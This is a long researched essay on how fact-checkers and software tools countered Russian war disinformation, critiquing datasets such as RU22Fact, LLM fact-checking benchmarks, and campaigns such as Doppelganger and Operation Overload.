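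In the first weeks of the invasion, Telegram channels and Russian radio stations told people in Kharkiv that the city had run out of food and water, or had already fallen. The local news outlet Gwara Media responded with Perevirka ("verification"), a chatbot to which anyone can send a text, photograph, video or link. According to Dooley's *Ukraine’s Gwara Media Fights For Truth in Kharkiv*, the outlet took on 100 volunteers, received up to 5,000 requests a day, and had to stop for a week at the end of April to reorganise. By January 2023 it had handled over 66,000 requests, and new ones had slowed to about 100 a day, many of them about lottery and credit card scams.

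Gwara Media's analysts do the checking for Perevirka, a bot that collects questions and delivers the answers, though people often describe it as an AI fact-checker. Ukrinform, the state news agency, reported in *Ukraine unveils AI-powered fact-check bot to counter Russian disinformation* that a team using AI tools would answer within minutes. Gwara Media's own targets are 48 hours if the answer is readily available and seven days if the request needs a deeper look.

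Dooley reports that the team marked 2,546 requests "Lack of Evidence", apparently about a third of those it handled in August and September 2022. These included rumours that Putin was dying of various illnesses. That share would be a poor result for a program built to give verdicts, but it probably accurately reflects what people in a city near the front were hearing.

A bot like this can also collect rumours from private family or neighbourhood groups when a member forwards them. Monitoring software can copy posts from public Telegram channels but has no access to those groups.

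### The rest of the toolbox

Most of the other programs in newsrooms also help with one step of a check and leave the verdict to a person.

| Tool | What the software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Fact Check Explorer | Searches published fact-checks by words or picture | Decides whether the old verdict fits the new claim |
| Perevirka | Collects questions and returns answers | Nearly all of the checking |
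| Osavul | Tracks how stories spread across platforms | Decides which are false and worth debunking |
| Hamilton 2.0 | Searches output of Russian, Chinese and Iranian officials and state media by keyword | Traces and judges the claim |
| Google Pinpoint | Turns speeches and interviews into searchable text | Corrects the transcript and finds the claims |
| Reverse image search | Finds other copies of a picture | Establishes where and when someone took it |
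| Deepfake-o-meter | Runs several detectors on one clip | Interprets results that may conflict |
| Tank Classifier | Names the tank or artillery vehicle in a picture | Confirms the identification |

Churanova describes how StopFake uses several of these tools. Pinpoint turns Putin's speeches, which can last for hours, into timed transcripts that list the people and places he mentioned. Hamilton 2.0, run by an American think tank, then helps show which state outlets repeated a line and on which platforms. Deepfake-o-meter's detectors disagreed about a fake video of Zelensky, which Churanova presents as a reason not to rely on such tools alone. She also uses Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web and links to its sources, but warns against trusting it completely or giving it documents from a sensitive investigation.

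Central European fact-checkers had fewer tools in their own languages. *Our AI tools will support the Central European fact-checkers*, from the Slovak research institute KInIT, sets out plans for four programs, each covering one step of fact-checking, drawn up after interviews and surveys with nine fact-checkers from five organisations. KInIT wanted the tools to work in Slovak, Czech and Polish, for which support was insufficient or missing. At the time, one person checked all the suspicious Slovak content on Facebook that came through Meta's fact-checking programme.

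By 2026 reverse image search was less useful against some disinformation, because AI-generated videos have no real original to find. Maldita.es reported that an AI-generated video of a weeping man with a Ukrainian flag on his sleeve, begging not to go to the front, spread on X in 13 languages in late 2025. In February 2026 StopFake found 14 TikTok posts showing invented soldiers arguing with invented politicians, with more than 3.7 million views in total. Ani Grigoryan of the Armenian outlet CivilNet told Maldita.es that AI was spreading existing storylines faster and in more languages without adding new ones. If so, tools that match narratives should remain more useful than tools that match images.

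In Jacobsen's *Inside Ukraine’s Fight Against Kremlin Lies*, Churanova recommended checking where a clip first appeared and whether any reputable outlet had reported it, then looking for flaws in the face, voice and background, and only then running detection software.

### What fact-checkers needed and what they distrusted

The broadest evidence comes from Dierickx and Lindén's *Screens as Battlefields* (2024). They interviewed seven Belgian and Nordic fact-checkers in March and April 2022, then circulated a questionnaire at the IFCN's conference in Oslo that June. They received 85 replies from 46 countries, with 39 of the replies from Europe and 31 from Asia. Between September 2022 and August 2023, they interviewed another 20 fact-checkers in 20 countries. When the questionnaire asked what made it difficult to check claims about the war, 75% of respondents named access to reliable sources,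 72% languages, 66% finding experts and 57% having the right tools.

Tools were a problem for more than half of respondents, but a smaller one than sources or languages. The survey covered people at an international conference, and only about one in six of them chose to answer, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The order of the problems is believable because it fits the interviews. Fact-checkers said they couldn't fully trust either side because both were fighting the war. They distinguished "soft" Ukrainian propaganda, meant to keep up troops' morale, from "hard" Russian campaigns that produced falsehoods faster than fact-checkers could follow.

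Fact-checkers in countries near Ukraine generally had an easier time, particularly with languages and experts. Elsewhere, fact-checkers used machine translation for Russian and Ukrainian posts and worried about errors. Some also needed translation into their own language, and speakers of smaller languages such as Finnish and Azerbaijani wanted more accurate tools. Distance also made it harder to work out where a video was filmed. A Norwegian fact-checker compared the scarce street-level and satellite images of the war zone with the thousands available for Washington, DC, and a German fact-checker said satellite imagery could require a paid subscription.

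A Czech respondent said that much Russian disinformation came from Telegram and was often difficult to trace to its source. Social media companies also remove the time and location data from pictures that users upload. A German fact-checker said that Meta's tool for alerting partner organisations to suspicious posts missed relevant ones. Several teams lost another source when Meta shut CrowdTangle, a service for following what spread on its platforms. *Fact-checking the war in Ukraine, or when the screens have become battlefields*, Dierickx and Lindén's shorter account of the study, reports that many respondents dreamed of a single tool that would monitor every platform at once.

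Software would not have solved the staffing problem. The smallest organisations couldn't check everything, and some checked claims about the war only if they did serious harm in their own country. A Greek fact-checker faced five or six lawsuits, one from a pro-Russian member of parliament, and said they could lead to self-censorship. A colleague recalled that a talented young journalist in Latvia "couldn't take it anymore". In Ghana, a fact-checker took a break because most of the videos of killings and bombings that people sent turned out to be real.

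For *From Trust to Truth*, Solopova (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, software developers and officials in Germany and Ukraine. She found AI already in daily use for transcription, subtitles, reverse image search and summaries of long reports. The team at VoxUkraine, a Ukrainian organisation with a large database of debunked propaganda, was more reluctant to automate judgement. It tried several times to define a task for an AI system and concluded that there was none it was ready to hand over.

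VoxUkraine found that the tools were usually right when they flagged something as false but missed a lot that a person would have caught, so their precision was good and their recall was poor. The software got the easy cases right, but those take little time to check anyway. VoxUkraine also found that image tools worked much worse on screenshots, which is how pictures often circulate.

The German newsrooms' complaints were about accountability. Chatbots gave the broadcaster RBB invented page numbers and different answers to the same question, a problem for a newsroom that must show how it reached a conclusion. CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, requires three people to review each check and hadn't settled whether an AI tool could count as the third. As a fourth reviewer, it would add work instead of saving it. These interviews date from when GPT-4o was OpenAI's current model, so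 the complaints about errors describe software that newer models have since replaced, but the question of who is responsible for a verdict remains whichever model a newsroom uses.

Solopova also asked 13 people how accurate a tool would have to be before they would use, offer or adopt it. Ukrainian fact-checkers put the minimum at 70% on average and German ones at about 93%. She then had 11 people rate 16 uses of AI on the four-point scale of the EU's AI Act, where 1 is an unacceptable risk and 4 a minimal one. They rated reverse image search safest, at 3.5, and claim matching almost as safe. German fact-checkers gave programs that label text, images or audio as factual or not about 1.7. With so few people, the national differences could easily reflect individual views, as Solopova acknowledges. But the ranking of the tools fits what newsrooms did, which was to adopt tools that find material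 and have their own staff judge it.

Researchers often built tools that newsrooms did not end up using. InVID, a browser extension for examining images and video, was the only older tool from the many partnerships between newsrooms and universities that Solopova's interviewees mentioned using. The broadcaster Deutsche Welle had worked for three or four years on Digger, a deepfake detection project, and still could not fully fit the result into its routine.

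### How far the debunks travelled

Researchers measured reach mostly on Twitter, because until 2023 they could collect its posts in bulk. Singh and colleagues collected tweets, including retweets, that linked to any of their 454 debunks or to the 750 web addresses those debunks had identified as carrying the false claims. They found 16,549 tweets sharing a debunk and 62,882 sharing the debunked material, almost four times as many.

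That ratio overstates the gap in one respect, because there were more false links than debunks to share. Each debunk appeared in about 36 tweets and each false link in about 84, a ratio of 2.3. Accounts sharing debunks also had more followers, 21,790 on average against 6,814 for accounts sharing false links. Multiplying tweets by average followers gives about 361 million possible views for the debunks and 428 million for the false material. This estimate is very rough, since followers overlap, most never see a given tweet, and a few huge accounts pull the averages up, but it does show that a count of tweets is a poor measure of audience.

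In other respects the ratio probably understates the spread of the falsehoods. The count excludes tweets that repeated a false claim without a link, though it also excludes people who corrected one in their own words. About 30% of the false links led to Facebook, where people could share the original post without those shares appearing in Twitter's data. But a person who shares a link to a Russian state outlet may be mocking it. The study shows that debunks circulated less on Twitter than the material they debunked, but not how much their audiences differed.

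Singh and colleagues went further and concluded that debunks eventually reduce disinformation. They used a Granger test to check whether the past values of one series improve predictions of another that are based on its own past. Daily numbers of debunk tweets helped predict later numbers of disinformation tweets, and the reverse was also true. In their model, a sudden rise in debunks led to a brief rise in disinformation and then a decline. But attention to almost any story rises and then falls, and a dramatic event would set off both the false claims and the debunks. The same pattern would appear even if the debunks had no effect, so the test is weak evidence that they worked.

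*Too Little, Too Late* (Shahi and Mejova, 2025) studied individual tweets that fact-checkers had rated false or partly false. The researchers extracted the tweets from 7,702 articles about the war, published by 52 fact-checking sites between February 2022 and March 2023. They checked by hand that each tweet was the one the article had examined, which left 1,010. Only 575 of these were different tweets, because organisations had often debunked the same one. For 500 of the 575, posted by 428 accounts, the researchers also had retweet records from a collection made as the tweets appeared. Those 500 tweets had received 877,579 retweets in total.

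The most important result is how late the debunks appeared. Half of the tweets had collected 90% of their retweets within 28 hours, while the median debunk came six days after the tweet. Software that cut half a day from a six-day check would still leave the article far too late for most people who had seen the tweet. Claim matching could do better with a recycled falsehood because the check already exists when the new post appears. For a new claim, somebody would have to notice it, investigate and publish within about a day, and running software for longer hours doesn't make sources available.

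When Shahi and Mejova checked the tweets in May 2024, about 84% were still available, and only one carried a notice that it had broken the rules. About 7% were gone because Twitter had suspended the accounts, and the people who posted them had probably deleted another 9%. The researchers couldn't tell whether Twitter had quietly shown some tweets to fewer people. Many of the tweets were only partly false, so not all of them should necessarily have been removed. Shahi and Mejova suggest labelling such tweets with a link to the fact-check, even after most of the audience has moved on.

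Of the tweets hostile to Russia, 90% stayed online, compared with 79% of those hostile to Ukraine. Shahi and Mejova suggest that Twitter, as a Western company, may have been less inclined to act against falsehoods about an adversary. However, almost all of the difference comes from suspended accounts, which Twitter could have suspended for other things they did.

Twitter had verified the identity of 39% of the accounts that posted the falsehoods, which did not come mainly from bots or anonymous accounts. Accounts with several tweets on the list included Russia's foreign ministry, the Kyiv Independent, the British defence ministry and Maxar. Fact-checkers use Maxar's satellite pictures as evidence, so a few tweets may have passed the manual check because articles had cited them as evidence. The researchers say the sample also leans towards popular posts, the English language and Western fact-checkers.

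Neither study covers Meta's fact-checking programme, through which fact-checks were most likely to reach people who hadn't looked for them. Meta paid outside organisations, including StopFake and VoxUkraine, to flag misleading posts on Facebook, but ended the programme in the United States in 2025. The studies also didn't measure whether readers believed the debunks they saw.

### Whether fact-checkers in a country at war can be impartial

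StopFake began working for Facebook in March 2020, which soon raised questions about its independence. In July the Ukrainian outlet Zaborona published an article alleging friendly ties between the site's leaders and the Ukrainian far right, based partly on photographs of one presenter with far-right musicians. *Zaborona vs. StopFake* (Starchenko, 2020) reports that many Ukrainian journalists called the article weak and said it relied on guilt by association, while others welcomed it as a bold start to a discussion of the far right. StopFake's supervisory board called the allegations untrue and pointed out that the presenter had also been photographed with a rabbi, which didn't make him a member of the rabbi's synagogue. Zaborona's co-founder Katerina Sergatskova left the country with her family after people online threatened to kill her and posted her address.

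The New York Times' *Fighting False News in Ukraine, Facebook Fact Checkers Tread a Blurry Line* (2020) raised a difficulty separate from the allegations about individuals. Facebook's partners pledge not to concentrate their checks "on any one side", but StopFake was founded to refute Russian propaganda.

After the full-scale invasion, StopFake wrote in its application for the IFCN (2023) assessment that its checks mostly concerned Russian disinformation and that every participant in the information war against Ukraine "must be punished". Oleg Khomenok, an outside assessor, nevertheless found that it met all the criteria, including the one against favouring a side. He reached the same conclusion about VoxCheck, VoxUkraine's fact-checking project, in another IFCN (2023) assessment. He put VoxCheck's output at up to 60 publications a day, which is hard to reconcile with the 22 a week in its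 own application. Outside standards are useful, but these reviews don't look very thorough.

A government body that rates speech has a more serious conflict of interest. In July 2022 Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation, part of the country's National Security and Defence Council, published a list of people it accused of promoting Russian propaganda. The list included the American senator Rand Paul and the political scientist John Mearsheimer. The Centre told UnHerd (2022) that it looked for people who systematically repeated any of eight narratives. One was that the killings in Bucha were fake, which is false. Another was that sanctions against Russia were not working, a question The Economist and The Guardian were debating at the time. According to the Washington Examiner's *Ukraine labels Americans for ‘Russian propaganda’ on blacklist*, the military analyst Edward Luttwak was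 listed for proposing referendums in Donetsk and Luhansk. The Centre later took the list down without explanation.

The same body recommended Perevirka to the public. Perevirka belongs to an independent outlet whose staff may not be members of a political party, according to Gwara Media's *Who are we?*. VoxCheck includes the Centre and the General Staff of the Ukrainian armed forces among the sources it may consult, alongside the UN, Reuters and Bellingcat. These two are reasonable sources for what the Ukrainian army has announced, but a weak basis for judging whether the announcement is true.

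Fact-checkers say that readers don't need to trust them if they can follow the evidence. VoxCheck links to its sources, publishes a check only if the proof is publicly available, and requires two people other than the author to approve each debunk. StopFake's policy, as of 2026, states that pro-Ukrainian claims must meet the same standard of evidence as other claims. It takes complaints through the IFCN and a European network of fact-checkers. CORRECTIV told Solopova that readers' trust in its process mattered more than their trust in any one conclusion, because it could then admit and correct mistakes openly.

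This is a good defence of any single verdict, and it is why the Bucha debunks hold up whoever wrote them, but it doesn't address the choice of what to check. A site that checks only one side can be right every time and still leave the impression that only that side lies. Fact-checkers as a group were more balanced. Of the 500 tweets in Shahi and Mejova's sample, 206 favoured Russia or attacked Ukraine, and 184 favoured Ukraine or attacked Russia. A program trained on StopFake's archive alone would see far fewer false claims that favour Ukraine, and could learn to treat a pro-Ukrainian claim as true because of whom it helps.

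## 2023 and 2024: teaching software to judge claims about the war

A program that judges claims has to learn from labelled examples of both true and false claims. Fact-checkers' archives contain few true ones, because checkers rarely write an article to confirm that something happened. Zeng and colleagues ran into this shortage when they built RU22Fact, the collection of war claims that includes the claim about the million soldiers. They took 6,035 claims from ten fact-checking sites, but only 83 of those were labelled "supported". To get more true examples, they added 9,998 headlines from six news sites and labelled them all "supported".

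The resulting dataset contains 16,033 claims published between February 2022 and June 2023. The fact-checking sites had used dozens of different ratings, which the team mapped by hand to three: supported, refuted and not enough information.

| Language | News headlines | Claims from fact-checking sites |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4,629 (CNN, BBC) | 4,063 (PolitiFact, Snopes, StopFake, AFP) |
| Ukrainian | 2,430 (Ukrainska Pravda) | 1,082 (StopFake) |
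| Russian | 2,000 (TASS) | 317 (Lenta.ru, Factcheck.kz) |
| Chinese | 939 (People's Daily, Xinhua) | 573 (three Chinese sites) |

### From claim to verdict

For each claim, the team asked a web-connected language model, such as Microsoft's New Bing or the Chinese model Spark, for five relevant news items with their sources and content. The model searched, read and summarised in one step. The team had first tried this on X-Fact, the older multilingual dataset. People who rated 100 samples gave the summaries 3.5 out of 5 for containing enough information, against 2.4 for the search results that came with X-Fact. The verdicts improved much less, with the F1 score rising by about 1.5 points on familiar kinds of claim and by 2.4 points on languages and sources the program had not trained on.

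A second program weighed the evidence. It used multilingual BERT, a language model from 2018, to turn the claim and each sentence of evidence into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then compared each sentence with the claim using attention, a calculation that gives more weight to the relevant parts of a text. For each sentence, this produced another list of numbers, meant to capture whether the sentence supports or contradicts the claim. The program averaged these lists and chose a label from the average.

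Averaging is a poor way to weigh evidence in a war. It gives a sentence from a ministry's press release as much weight as one describing a dated satellite photograph, and it counts the press release four times if four articles repeat it.

A third program wrote the explanation. During training, it was rewarded when a separate classifier could identify the correct label from the explanation alone. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored better than the team's own programs, but Zeng and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 had written some of the reference explanations.

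### What the evidence added

Zeng and colleagues also ran the verdict program with parts of its input missing or swapped:

| What the program read | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The claim and its evidence | 60.56 |
| The evidence without the claim | 59.68 |
| The claim without any evidence | 57.93 |
| The claim with evidence picked at random | 57.35 |

Multilingual BERT scored 57.93 on the test claims when it was given only the claim, and evidence added 2.63 points. Zeng and colleagues took this gain to mean that the claim does not contain enough information to check it. That is surely true, but the claim-only score was still about 31 points higher than the 27 or so that a program would get by answering "supported" every time. Multilingual BERT came out more than three years before the invasion, so it can't have remembered what happened. The extra points must have come from the wording and subjects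 of the claims.

The way the team assembled the dataset makes this easy. Nearly every "supported" claim is a headline, and nearly every other claim is something a fact-checker thought suspicious. Headlines have a recognisable style, and a claim such as "1,000,000 Ukraine soldiers wiped out" does not read like one from CNN. Going by the label counts for the test claims in Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), *SEEK*, a program that only told the headlines from the other claims, and called all the others refuted, would score about 64 without checking any facts. That is higher than the full system scored.

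The program may have ignored the evidence and judged each claim by its wording alone, which would explain why random evidence lowered its scores so little. The scores don't prove this, and Zeng and colleagues had removed claims containing words that appeared under only one label, which would have eliminated the most obvious clues.

Even the gain of 2.63 points is uncertain. Only 148 of the 3,216 test claims are labeled "not enough information", but macro F1 gives them a third of the weight, so an improvement of eight points on those claims would account for the whole gain. Zeng and colleagues published one score for each setting, with no range from repeated runs.

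The score for evidence alone is just as odd. Nobody can check a claim without knowing what it is, so the evidence must have contained some other clue to the label.

### When the search finds the verdict

For the claim about the million soldiers, the evidence revealed the label by quoting a fact-check. The team had asked the language model for news from before May 2023 and told it to give only objective facts and not to verify them. The model replied that PolitiFact had found no basis for the claim and had rated it false. The date limit had plainly failed, since the claim did not appear until 25 May. The evidence stored in the dataset leaves out the rating but still cites the fact-check.

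Zeng and colleagues call this information leakage and list it among the dataset's limitations, though they don't say how often it happened. It mainly affects claims taken from fact-checking sites, and those claims are almost never labelled "supported". If the evidence mentions a fact-check, "supported" is therefore unlikely to be the right label, whatever the fact-check found.

Leakage probably also explains the highest score reported on RU22Fact. Kumar and colleagues trained three newer language models on the dataset. With the original summaries as evidence, the models reached a macro F1 of 70 to 73, so better models alone added about ten points. Kumar and colleagues then replaced the summaries with text from the web page each claim came from, splitting each page into passages wherever the topic shifted and giving the model the five passages closest in meaning to the claim. The score rose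 to about 90.

The source page for a headline is the article underneath it, and the source page for a PolitiFact claim is PolitiFact's article, including the ruling. Kumar and colleagues consider it a strength of their method that one passage can contain the claim, the investigation and the final refutation. But finding a published refutation is very little evidence that software can check a claim nobody has checked yet. On X-Fact, the method's best scores were 67 on familiar sources, 41 on unfamiliar sources and 30 on unfamiliar languages, including Russian.

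### Whose headlines count as true

Zeng and colleagues labelled the headlines "supported" because they regarded the outlets as reputable. They took 2,000 headlines from TASS, the Russian state news agency, and 939 from two Chinese outlets, the Communist Party's People's Daily and the state news agency Xinhua. For nearly the whole period, Russia's law against "fakes" allowed TASS to report only what the state permitted. Zeng and colleagues also took 259 claims from Lenta.ru, a Russian news site that was subject to the same law and that they counted as a fact-checker.

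TASS headlines make up 86% of the Russian-language claims. A program trained on them can learn to treat Russian sentences in the style of a news agency as true, and can also learn the agency's claims themselves. If the defence ministry announces that its troops have taken a town and TASS puts that in a headline, the announcement becomes part of the ground truth. The ground truth also includes 2,430 headlines from Ukrainska Pravda, an independent Ukrainian news site. Where the two outlets contradict each other, both versions are labelled "supported", one in Russian and one in Ukrainian. The easiest way for a program to fit both is to base its verdict on the language of the claim.

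Many TASS headlines are accurate in a narrow sense. "Defence ministry reports capture of town" is correct even if the town has not fallen, because the ministry did report it. Labelling the headline "supported" is therefore correct, but a reader who sees that label will probably think the town was captured.

Shahi, Seneviratne and Spaniol (2025) made the opposite choice in *SemCAFE* and listed TASS as an unreliable source. A TASS headline could therefore be a true claim in one dataset and an example of unreliable news in the other. Their program judges whole articles. They collected 46,020 articles about the war from outlets they considered trustworthy, and 3,407 that came from low-quality sites and that fact-checkers had rated false.

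After translating the articles into English, the program found the people, places and organisations in each one and looked up their types. Ukraine, for example, is a country, a country is an administrative district, and so on up to "physical entity". The program added up these types to give each article what Shahi and colleagues call a semantic fingerprint, which the classifier used along with the text. The classifier's macro F1 was 83, against 71 for a version of BERT. The lookup used a knowledge base compiled in 2017, two years before Zelensky became president, and he was missing from it.

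The improvement may well be real, but the labels describe the source more than the article. In one article labelled unreliable, the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported that Russia's ambassador in Washington had accused the United States of seeking a direct clash with Russia. The accusation is propaganda, but the ambassador may have made it. The classifier also used each article's country of origin. Shahi and colleagues divided the articles by class, not by outlet, so the same site could appear in both training and testing, and a program could do well by recognising sites.

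The program would also raise many false alarms. It caught 83% of the unreliable articles and accepted 89% of the reliable ones. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 2,800 articles in the full collection and wrongly flag about 5,100, because the collection has more than 13 reliable articles for every unreliable one. The reported precision of 79% makes sense only if the numbers of reliable and unreliable articles are much closer.

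### Trying to do without labels

Khairova, Galassi and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised approach for misinformation detection in Russia-Ukraine war news*, tried to avoid deciding in advance whom to trust. They gathered 16,526 articles from Ukrainian, Russian, Western and other outlets on nine events of 2022, including the killings in Bucha and the sinking of the Russian warship Moskva. They considered it "practically impossible" to get labels during the war, so they used an unsupervised method, which looks for patterns without being given any right answers. They assumed that if most outlets described an event in much the same way and one or two differed from all the rest, those one or two were probably untrustworthy.

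The researchers combined each outlet's articles on an event and measured how similar the combined texts were. Nearly all the similarity scores were between 91% and 99%. On the siege of the Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol, coverage by the Russian state channel RT differed slightly from the rest, but News Front, another Russian outlet, matched NBC News at 99.4%. Such a comparison easily misses important disagreements. After a missile hit the railway station in Kramatorsk, the two sides agreed that it had killed dozens of people but disagreed about who had fired it, and an article blaming Russia uses mostly the same words as one blaming Ukraine.

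The differences between outlets were clearer when the comparison used only sentences with verbs connected to the event. Khairova and colleagues report that the results confirmed their expectations for almost all nine events. Their example, the sinking of the Moskva, is not encouraging, because the outlet most similar to Reuters was RT. They caution that events with few articles gave erratic results, and that similarity alone "may not be enough". Without labels, they also could not measure how often the method was right.

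It is risky to assume that a source is lying because it disagrees with the others. On 25 February 2022, Russian outlets contradicted other outlets about the fate of the Snake Island guards, who were in fact alive.

In *Content-Based Unsupervised Fake News Detection on Ukraine-Russia War*, Shin, Sojdehei and colleagues (2023) grouped articles by topic and expected fake news to be more common in topics where the articles varied more. They tested this on about 1,000 labelled articles about the war in Syria, and the variation was not enough to detect fake news.

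### What newer systems score

RU22Fact's score of 60.56 came from an older type of model that few people would now choose for the job. Newer systems usually connect a general-purpose language model to a search engine and ask it for a verdict. Kupershtein, Zalepa and colleagues presented one in Ukraine in December 2024, in *AI-agent-based system for fact-checking support using large language models*. The system uses GPT-4o, looks first in a database of checked facts, and searches the web if it finds nothing there.

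Kupershtein and colleagues report an accuracy of 90%. One of their examples is a rumour that a draft office in the Kyiv region was raffling off exemptions from mobilisation. The system found reliable sources but confirmed the rumour, and refuted it only when they asked a second time. Gwara Media had already debunked the rumour, so the correct answer was available online.

AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims on many subjects with evidence from the web, is a harder test. In its 2025 contest, a verdict counted only if a language model judged the evidence behind it good enough by comparing it with reference evidence (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). The winning system, described in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), scored 0.33 out of 1, compared with 0.20 for the organisers' baseline. Scores for the verdict alone are much higher. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports 76.4% accuracy for a small language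 model whose searches were limited to pages older than the claim. Its comparison with GPT-4o was less controlled because OpenAI's search tool did not allow this limit.

*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) measured how much a language model benefits from evidence published after a claim was made. Lu and Setiawan tried to date every piece of evidence in AVeriTeC, then had the model judge 2,513 claims that were either supported or refuted. It was right 75.3% of the time with no evidence, 78.2% with evidence from before the claim, and 84.4% when it could also read later and undated pages. Evidence that a fact-checker could have had on the day therefore added about three points, and the later and undated pages added another six.

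Hindsight accounts for only part of those six points. Lu and Setiawan could find no evidence that was certainly older than the claim for 54% of the claims, and the gap was 9 points for those claims and 3.1 for the others. Some of the pages they excluded may have been old enough but had no usable date. The gap also depends on the dataset, and they found almost none in a second one, which contained few pages published after the claims.

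Models also gain hindsight from their training data, and no date limit can remove it. Lu and Setiawan hid the names of people, places and organisations in the claims and asked for verdicts without evidence. The share of true claims that the model correctly identified fell from 42% to 13%. An older model, trained before nearly all the claims were made, showed no such drop, which suggests that the newer one had been relying on training data about how events turned out. Overall accuracy barely changed, because most of the claims were false and the model now labelled more claims false. A current language model tested on RU22Fact would have the same advantage, since its training data probably covers how the events of 2022 ended.

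### Claims on the day they appear

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on fresh claims. It covers 737 events from world news in November 2025, and for each event it includes the evidence available three days before the headline date, on that date, and three days after. A language model wrote 4,392 claims about the events, divided evenly between real, fake and ambiguous, and people checked the labels.

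Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the best average of the 18 models tested. It gave the right final label to 52% of the claims with the earliest evidence, 80% with evidence from the day, and 82% three days later. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, reached 76% on the day and 77% afterwards. Stronger models released since then would probably score higher.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell when the evidence was insufficient. Three days before the headline, "ambiguous" was the right answer for 84% of the claims, and all 18 models were less accurate than a program that always gave that answer. GPT-5.2 was right 81% of the time. Qwen3-235B was right 67% of the time and often erred by giving a firm verdict too soon. The better models scored higher than the program on macro F1 because they recognised some of the claims that the evidence could already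 settle.

These results probably make the models look better at judging war claims than they are. The test claims are in English, and a language model wrote them from news reports, so nobody designed them to deceive. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) warns that tests limited to English political claims may overstate how reliable language models are, and the low scores on unfamiliar languages in X-Fact suggest the same.

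No published test seems to cover real claims about a war as they appear. Lu and Setiawan state that no dataset yet combines claims made after a model's training ended and dated evidence for each claim. Building one for a war would mean saving daily copies of pages from both sides' media and updating the labels as the evidence changed, as it did within days in the case of the Snake Island guards.

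## 2022 to 2026: campaigns that imitate, overload or sidestep fact-checkers

In the tests described so far, software judges claims one at a time. An information operation, meaning an organised campaign that hides its origin or coordinates many accounts and sites, rarely depends on any one claim. If a fact-checker shows that Zelensky's mother-in-law did not buy a villa in Egypt, the people who invented that story can invent another about a yacht. Some campaigns also make use of fact-checkers.

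### Copies of fact-checkers and newspapers

War on Fakes, the propaganda site that published its own "fact-checks" about Bucha, was set up the day before the invasion. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that its Russian site and Telegram channel were registered on 23 February 2022. An English site followed on 1 March. By 9 March the channel had over 625,000 subscribers, with help from Russian government accounts and the state broadcaster RT. In March 2023 Logically, a British company that analyses disinformation, identified the man behind it as Timofey Vasiliev, a former Russian journalist.

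When PolitiFact reviewed the site's articles in August 2022, it found disinformation that used familiar propaganda techniques to confuse readers. The International Fact-Checking Network objected that the site did not name its owners or say who paid for it. Roman Osadchuk of DFRLab thought the format worked because readers treat fact-checking as an authoritative source.

Software can also mistake imitation fact-checks for real ones. A claim-matching program that collected every article in the form of a fact-check would have stored "fake" as the verdict on genuine reports from Bucha. Someone has to decide which publishers to include, and the RU22Fact dataset counts Lenta.ru, a site under Russian censorship, among its fact-checkers. Blocking known impostors is not enough, because new ones appear. The US Justice Department seized the English version of War on Fakes in 2024, but the Russian version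 kept running. In 2025 the state news agency TASS helped launch a Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name is easy to confuse with that of the International Fact-Checking Network.

The operators of the Doppelganger campaign imitated the websites of outlets such as Der Spiegel and Le Point, using web addresses that looked almost like the real ones, and filled the copies with articles opposing support for Ukraine. The Brussels organisation EU DisinfoLab exposed the campaign in September 2022. That December, Meta linked it to two Russian companies, Struktura and the Social Design Agency, which led to EU sanctions, according to the Ukrainian media watchdog Detector Media. Res Publica's *Doppelganger Strikes Back* (2024) summarises an EU report on the campaign's efforts to influence the European Parliament elections of June 2024. EEAS (2026), the latest annual report on foreign manipulation from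 the EU's diplomatic service, describes the campaign as still active in 2025, with a new audience of Hebrew speakers.

Every forged article contains at least two false claims, the one in the text and the claim that Der Spiegel published it. Software can refute the second without any information about Ukraine, by comparing the site's address with the real one. A program that identifies an outlet by its logo or style would mistake the forgery for the original, as would one that accepts any text with the outlet's name on it. Even a perfect address check only catches sites that already exist, and the operators can register another.

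### Sending the fakes to the fact-checkers

The people behind Operation Overload want fact-checkers to see their fakes. The Russian activist group Antibot4Navalny and the news agency AFP described part of the campaign in January 2024 and called it Matryoshka, after the nesting dolls. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart et al., 2024) traces the campaign back to August 2023. The report came from Reset Tech, a non-profit that tracks disinformation, and CheckFirst, a Finnish software company. VIGINUM, the French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, published its own account the same month as that report.

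One of the fakes, from May 2024, shows Paris graffiti of the three-eyed fish from *The Simpsons*. French media had just reported concerns about the water in the Seine, where Olympic swimmers were due to compete. Forensic software found strong signs of editing around the fish. Other fakes imitate news videos from broadcasters such as Euronews or show screenshots of invented articles.

A fake usually appeared first on Russian-language Telegram channels and then on pro-Kremlin websites, including the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish such material in bulk. Two or three accounts then posted it on X. According to VIGINUM's *Matriochka* (2024), two or three more accounts began replying to news organisations and fact-checkers with the post 30 to 45 minutes later, asking them to check whether it was real. A round covered 50 to 150 targets, with a reply about every 45 seconds. VIGINUM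 had counted at least 90 rounds since September 2023, aimed at more than 500 accounts in over 60 countries. Fact-checkers also received emails with the same links and subject lines such as "Please check".

People seem to have done much of this work by hand. VIGINUM found operators pasting in one another's text and tagging the wrong accounts, including a user called "lobs" whom they had probably confused with the magazine Le Nouvel Obs. The emails arrived on weekdays and stopped for the Ascension Day holiday.

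Most of these fakes are not hard to refute, since Euronews, for example, can say whether it made a video. But the operators may want their fakes refuted. In February 2024 a journalist at CORRECTIV replied to one of the emails with an assessment of the stories. The sender answered respectfully and asked whether the work could "be seen by as many people as possible".

Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and established news outlets about a sample of about 50 of the campaign's fakes, with dozens of articles on some of them. Much of this work was duplicated. The New Arab's *Pro-Russian disinfo campaign targets TNA sister publication* identifies two cases in which the campaign disrupted the work of fact-checking outlets. Recorded Future (2024), an American security company, credited the campaign with moderate success among fact-checkers.

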